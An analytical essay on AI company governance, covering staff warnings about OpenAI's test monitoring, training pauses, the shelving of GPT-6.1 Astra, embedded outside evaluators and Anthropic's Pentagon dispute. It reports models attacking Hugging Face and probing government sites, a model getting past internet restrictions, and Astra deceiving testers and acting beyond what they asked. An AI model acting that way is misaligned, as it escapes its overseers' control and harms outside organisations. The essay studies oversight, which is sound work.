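The study predates most of today's release procedures, and its sample is small. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed the people with the most serious stories. It may equally have missed contented staff who saw no reason to take part.

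Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80 per cent of whom had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't carry out. This figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations that were carried out, since an auditor who saw clients adopt 19 out of 20 would be among the 80 per cent.

### The warnings about test monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures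 followed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the investigation (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He said the company had kept updating its safety work as models improved, but recognised that it needed to improve faster.

Journalists saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed rests on the word of the employees, who spoke anonymously, but OpenAI's own account supports them on the main point. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", so some models could act on other software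 without being monitored.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its more capable models. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use, so closing the gap earlier would have required money as well as time.

The executives answered the emails, so it is more accurate to say that they overruled the warning than that they ignored it. That is a worse result for people who trust reporting channels, because the warning reached people with the power to act and they put the release date first. According to 杨, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions. As president, Brockman also has products to release.

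The monitoring the employees wanted might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's responders noticed suspicious activity in late June and let the test continue, so better monitoring might only have produced another alert that someone decided was not serious enough to stop work.

Other OpenAI staff warned senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information about the company's technology, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some concluded from the response that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

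Those warnings were about spies and thieves, so they don't show that anyone foresaw an attack by OpenAI's own models. Reuters' five sources also spoke after OpenAI had found a recording device in an executive conference room, which may have made the old warnings seem sharper in hindsight. But they took their concerns to the directors, which is as far as most proposals for better reporting channels aim to get them.

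### The Tumbler Ridge account

An objection can also fail when no launch date is at stake. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees discussed the account and some urged managers to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school.

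OpenAI replied that the conversations had not met its standard for informing the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said reporting users too readily could invade their privacy and distress young people and their families. After the attack, it gave the police information about the account. It then relaxed its standard and said it would report the same account under the new standard.

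OpenAI has a better defence here than over test monitoring. Many people write violent stories or say alarming things to a chatbot, and a company that reported all of them would send armed police to the homes of many innocent people. The employees who wanted to report this user turned out to be right, but the public doesn't know how many other accounts they would have reported on similar evidence. No one can say whether the police would have prevented the attack, either.

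OpenAI seems to have rejected the objection because of a rule and a genuine concern about privacy, so the case doesn't fit well with the view that companies override their staff for profit. But OpenAI had written the rule itself, and changed it only after people had died. A panel with experience of threats and policing might have questioned the word "imminent" before then, since someone can plan an attack for months. Staff worried about this account had to make that argument while deciding what to do about one user.

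### The two training pauses

OpenAI also provides the best recent evidence that a company will stop work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed some of it under tighter controls. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it disclosed on 18 August was part of the same response. The halt came in July, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

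OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had already slowed the release of its forthcoming Astra model on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a White House official saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of that delay, so the government doesn't appear to have ordered it.

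Rivals didn't have to follow OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay with no assurance that its main competitor would share it, which sceptics say a company under commercial pressure won't do.

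Still, this pause came after an attack that OpenAI had to explain publicly. Employees had earlier warned by email of a weakness in testing, but OpenAI didn't pause until weeks after the attack exposed one. The attack probably persuaded executives in a way that the emails had not.

The pause was also short. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its large training run, judged for itself that it had met them, and restarted the run on 28 August. It did have evidence that its safeguards were improving. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts, while Astra never did. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was safe enough to release.

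Before the second pause, OpenAI had made a written argument, called a safety case, that the training was safe. It assumed that a model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if one did. On 20 September a model got past the restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

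This is close to what supporters of formal review hope for. When someone has written down the assumptions that make a test safe, an employee who finds that one is false can show her managers that their own argument for continuing no longer works, rather than having to persuade them to trust her sense of danger. As far as is publicly known, the two employees who sent emails earlier in the year had no failed assumption to point to.

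But outside pressure had been building before OpenAI announced the wider pause. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had talked to staff about a joint pause with rivals. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that discussion followed employee resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers.

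Some of the pressure went the other way. President Donald Trump told reporters that week that America would not be "putting on brakes", and Condon says Trump believed fears about AI were overblown. The pause may also have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI may have been able to use some of the idle training computers to serve customers.

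It seems most likely that internal evidence led the company to stop the first training run on 20 September, and that public pressure made it easier to stop the rest. It is not publicly known who gave the wider order. Altman may have acted alone, the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or the foundation's safety committee may have insisted on it. Each possibility would support a different view of which governance structures work.

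OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October and has since made it easier to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The faster cutoff helps only if the people watching a test decide to use it.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed concerns from its own researchers, looks most like a successful objection. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that in internal tests the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

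Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That persistence was probably much of the model's commercial appeal. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

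OpenAI had set a release date for a model that customers would probably have wanted, but it gave up the release after its own staff found the test results troubling. No customer had been hurt by the model, and no regulator had forbidden it. The case suggests that internal objections can sometimes stop a launch.

Skeptics could point first to the timing. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, during its second pause and one day before AI executives were due at the White House. Releasing a deceptive model a few weeks later would have been reckless politically as well as technically. The company had also launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month, so it had new products to sell while it worked on the faults. The same test results might have led to a different decision in a quiet year with a rival ahead.

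Jain explained the decision publicly, but she may not have made it, since OpenAI's framework left it to the company's leadership. Reporters also disagreed about what the leadership had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray and Gangwar described a cancellation. These accounts can both be partly right, because a company can abandon one version and release a corrected one later.

This decision and the emails about test monitoring came from the same company in the same year, under the same safety framework and largely the same executives, so formal structure can't easily explain why the outcomes differed. The researchers in September had test results from a particular model, whereas the employees who wrote the emails were warning of what poor monitoring might miss. The researchers also spoke after a public disaster. Two cases can't show which difference mattered more. I expect objections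 to be most likely to succeed when staff have test results and a disaster has already happened, but a company should worry if its staff can't succeed without the disaster.

### Why the known cases mislead

OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Without that report, outsiders might have noticed only that no new model arrived in October. Other companies may have dropped dangerous products without outsiders knowing.

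The companion chatbot shows how this happens. Suppose the tester objects and the chief executive delays the launch by three months. The public doesn't learn of the delay because the company never announced a launch date. The tester has no grievance to take to a journalist, and the company doesn't want to advertise that its bot encouraged self-harm. Now suppose the chief executive overrules her and a teenager dies. The family sues, its lawyers obtain her report, and the case becomes a well-known example of a company ignoring its staff.

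A made-up example shows how much this selection problem can distort the picture. Suppose that staff across the industry raise 400 serious objections in a year, that companies act on 300 of them, and that 1 per cent of the successful objections and 10 per cent of the failed ones become public. Newspaper readers would hear of three successes and ten failures, and would conclude that companies act on 23 per cent of objections, when the true figure is 75 per cent.

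The same thirteen stories could come from a much worse industry, in which companies acted on only 100 of the 400 objections. If about one objection in thirty became public whatever the outcome, readers would again hear of roughly three successes and ten failures. Readers can't tell the two industries apart from the public cases without some idea of how cases become public.

The distortion may sometimes run the other way, with the public record overstating how often objections succeed. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to publicise the products it turned down, as Microsoft and Google have done. If a company overrules an objection to a chatbot and nobody can prove that the chatbot harmed anyone, the objection can stay private. Confidentiality agreements hide more of the failed objections, and may be why some people declined to speak to Ali and colleagues.

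Hindsight also makes it hard to judge executives who set warnings aside. After a disaster, journalists search old emails for somebody who predicted it, and in a company with thousands of worried, intelligent employees they will often find one. They don't usually search for warnings about things that never happened. An executive may have received fifty urgent emails that month and been right to put most of them aside. A correct warning in an inbox is therefore weak evidence that the executive was careless in general, though this doesn't excuse leaving a known gap in monitoring.

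Some objections are never raised. A tester who has watched colleagues lose similar arguments may decide not to object. The company's records would then contain few objections and hardly any overruled ones, just as they would if its products were safe. Asking employees in a survey whether they have kept a serious concern to themselves, and why, could help distinguish the two cases.

### Records that would settle the question

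Companies could replace much of this guesswork by publishing each year how many cases their reviewers examined, how many products the company changed as a result, how many it refused to release, and how often executives overruled the reviewers. The overruling figure would be the most useful, but it is also the one companies are least likely to publish voluntarily.

The published record is incomplete. Microsoft reports how many cases are submitted for review but not how many it refuses, and the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

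Totals of refusals and delays would need some detail to be useful, because a company could refuse fifty trivial features a year and never delay an important product. Companies should group cases by the severity of the possible harm and give the length of each delay or a rough range for its cost. If companies regularly accepted long delays to major products on their reviewers' advice, sceptics of internal review would have to concede a good deal, though supporters would have to concede more if executives overruled the reviewers in most of the expensive cases.

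Some results would remain ambiguous. A company with no refusals might design its products well from the start, or its reviewers might have learned not to refuse anything. Each file should therefore record the reviewers' recommendation before an executive responds to it. Otherwise a reviewer who expects to lose can soften a refusal into a request for small changes, and the statistics won't count it as an overruling. Companies should also record a year later whether the harm the reviewers feared happened, including after launches that went ahead against their advice. Over time, these checks would show whether executives were overruling false alarms or good warnings.

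For each pause, a company could publish a slightly different record: the date of the first internal warning, the date work stopped, who ordered the pause and who had recommended it. If OpenAI did this for August and September, readers could see whether its staff had asked for a halt before the problem became public.

Companies have fair objections to publishing all this. Details of a refused product could reveal their plans to competitors, and a description of a dangerous weakness could help an attacker. Publishing annual totals some months late would avoid most of these risks. An outside auditor could confidentially read a random sample of the files, including cases that reviewers closed without objection, and check that a "change" was more than a new line in the terms of service.

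The main remaining drawback of reporting overruled objections is embarrassment. A company that reported twelve would look worse than a rival that reported none, even if the rival had stopped its staff from writing them down. No company therefore has much incentive to go first, and a legal requirement on all the largest developers would probably work better than another voluntary promise. Complying would take little extra work, since a company that runs a proper review process already has the files and only needs to count them.

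## Can a body the company created stay independent of it?

Even if a company published how often its executives overrule reviewers, it would still choose those reviewers and could dismiss them. Supporters of internal governance think careful design can protect a body from this control, for example by committing its funding years in advance. Sceptics expect a company to weaken any body it has set up once that body becomes expensive. Either side may be right about some parts of independence and wrong about others, so it helps to consider the four questions behind the independence ladder separately: appointment, pay, information and dismissal.

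Outsiders and directors face these problems too. Google closed its external council after nine days, and when OpenAI's new structure took effect, most of its foundation's directors also sat on the board they were supposed to oversee. But a team of employees is the most exposed, because the company is the answer to all four questions.

### Four teams inside companies

Google's dispute with its Ethical AI team began over what the team could publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked Google to explain how it had reached that decision, and said that if it didn't, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google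 fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and that reviewers had received it too late. Those criticisms may have been fair, but they came from people at a company building the technology the paper criticised. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google had announced that a vice president, Marian Croak, would lead its responsible AI research. In May it announced plans to double the team to 200, but everyone doing the work knew what had happened to the team's previous leaders.

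Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products, had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation had cut the team to about seven the previous autumn and that Microsoft had since laid off the remaining members as part of 10,000 job cuts. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI.

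OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of computing power. The company created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received nearly that much and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other research groups.

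The facts about OpenAI's preparedness team are less clear. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, assigned the team to test for and forecast catastrophic risks and to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and had described the change as streamlining before a share sale. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects such as biological risk, and that nobody seems to have lost a job.

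OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team. It said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this arrangement is still a team, since both accept that responsibility is now divided by subject.

### Spreading the work or weakening it

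Microsoft and OpenAI both told their critics that the work continued elsewhere in the company. This arrangement can work well, because a specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a feature months before a central team does and can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, only about a third of them full time.

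But a headcount doesn't show whether these people can do what the old team could. Suppose the companion chatbot company closes its central review office and moves the tester into the product team. She now sees every new version of the bot, but the head of the product writes her appraisal, and she can reach the executives only through him. The company could hire four more testers on the same terms and still have weakened its safety work.

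To tell whether a company spread the safety work or reduced the old team's power, an outsider would need to know who sets the specialists' pay, how much of their week they spend on safety, and whether they can still take a concern to the same senior people without their manager's permission. The company could also compare the year before the change with the year after. If its reviewers delayed or altered about as many serious launches in both years, it probably spread the work. If the old team's unfinished recommendations disappeared along with the team, the company probably reduced the team's power. None of these companies has published such a comparison.

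The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Two months after the reported break-up, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results that Jain explained to the press, so the testers still had some influence. But the company did not list loss of control among the subjects that had their own leader, and the Midas Project said the same danger was missing from OpenAI's published assessments. Both omissions could be a coincidence, but a team responsible for every catastrophic risk would be more likely to notice the gap.

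### Outside assessors inside the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. These evaluators already have another employer, so an AI company can end their access but can't fire them.

Assessors also want to work inside the company because testing a finished model may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, stood to gain from wider access, but the argument is sound because some of the worst risks come from models that only the company's staff use.

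Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what advanced models can do. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

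In November, OpenAI announced four assessors, each with a narrow job, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

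The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI assessors that have described theirs in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
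| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof of what staff say | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must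 involve the company before any substantive conversation. That requirement may well deter an employee who wants to report her own manager. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. An unreleased research model was involved in the July attack. If Transluce found the same tendency in such a model this month, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and can hear its complaints about access. This gives the committee something it has needed, a source of information that doesn't depend on executives. But the public would have to trust the committee to act.

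These terms are still much better than OpenAI's earlier ones. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that assessors needed written approval before publishing anything and that the contract terms were confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it should come with a deadline, because a company could otherwise delay an embarrassing report until it no longer mattered.

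### Who pays the assessors

METR took no money from Anthropic for its largest assessment there, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford this, since its *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce isn't taking a fee from OpenAI either. Both are clearly more financially independent of the companies than any internal team is.

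In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is funding the work directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture therefore has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet. It deserves credit for admitting this, but the conflict of interest remains.

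An assessor that refuses payment from AI companies can still have other ties to them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That may be right, but few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked or lived alongside each other. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave only independent assessors who lack the expertise to avoid being fooled.

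### METR's findings and Anthropic's redactions

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave them more than they had expected, though the company could refuse individual requests. They did not ask to try its unreleased models.

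But they could compare two versions of the same document. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

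METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was not false, but it left out the most important doubt, and only someone with the private version could have known about the omission.

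METR also made its own estimate, for October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main calculation from benchmarks gave 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, so the conclusion rested partly on other evidence.

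METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, especially for a company that has called on the whole industry to slow down, but it could also justify hiding almost anything commercially valuable. METR was able to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

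Readers can learn less from a redacted verdict in AI than in accounting. An auditor applies settled rules, so investors can learn much from the auditor's signature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might escape human control, so relying on experts' private judgement is risky. Other researchers need the evidence to develop better methods. Without a veto, Anthropic could not stop METR from reaching an awkward conclusion, but it could limit how well METR could defend that conclusion by redacting the evidence.

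Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have prompted the statement, but securities law also gave the company a reason to be careful.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but an American bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. They can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and deliberately obstructing them is a crime. If they find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop and can remove the executives responsible.

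METR can do none of this. Anthropic invited it in, can refuse its requests and can end the arrangement. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited anyone or claimed to provide "meaningful oversight". Its access has improved greatly since then, but it has gained no legal authority. METR has already corrected the public account of an important risk, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that embedding METR cannot be a meaningful check. But METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything about that risk.

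Bank regulation also shows that company money need not ruin independence. National banks fund their regulator through fees, but the regulator sets the fees, and a bank that dislikes its examiner still has to pay. Accenture's position is weaker because Anthropic decides whether to keep paying it. A compulsory levy on the largest AI developers, distributed by a public body, would solve much of that problem without waiting for money from taxpayers or donors.

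METR is more useful to the public than a bank examiner in one respect, because it publishes its reports. Examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors generally don't learn of a warning until after a bank has failed. Having legal powers also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. AI assessors would benefit from a right of entry and a regulator able to act on their findings, but they should keep the right to publish.

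### A customer that rejects the limits

Independence from shareholders does not protect a company from a powerful customer. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems.

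The Pentagon had a serious argument. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while Anthropic's managers do not, and a commander can't have a supplier withdraw permission halfway through an operation. Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to sell something, as any company may, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic would have had little to complain about if the government had only cancelled the contract, but the designation also discouraged other military suppliers from using Claude.

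Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

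This is better evidence of a company keeping an expensive promise than anything in the internal teams' record. It is weaker evidence for independent bodies, because Amodei announced the refusal himself and nothing public shows that the company's trustees or anyone else made him do it. Anthropic could also bear the cost, since it sold shares to the public in November with the designation still in force. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in quickly.

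The appeals court's reasoning could make such refusals harder. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every limit on use depends on such an ability, whether the company builds the limit into the model or withdraws the service when a customer breaks the rules, as Microsoft did with an Israeli intelligence unit. If the ruling survives, a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon will have a reason to give up that ability.
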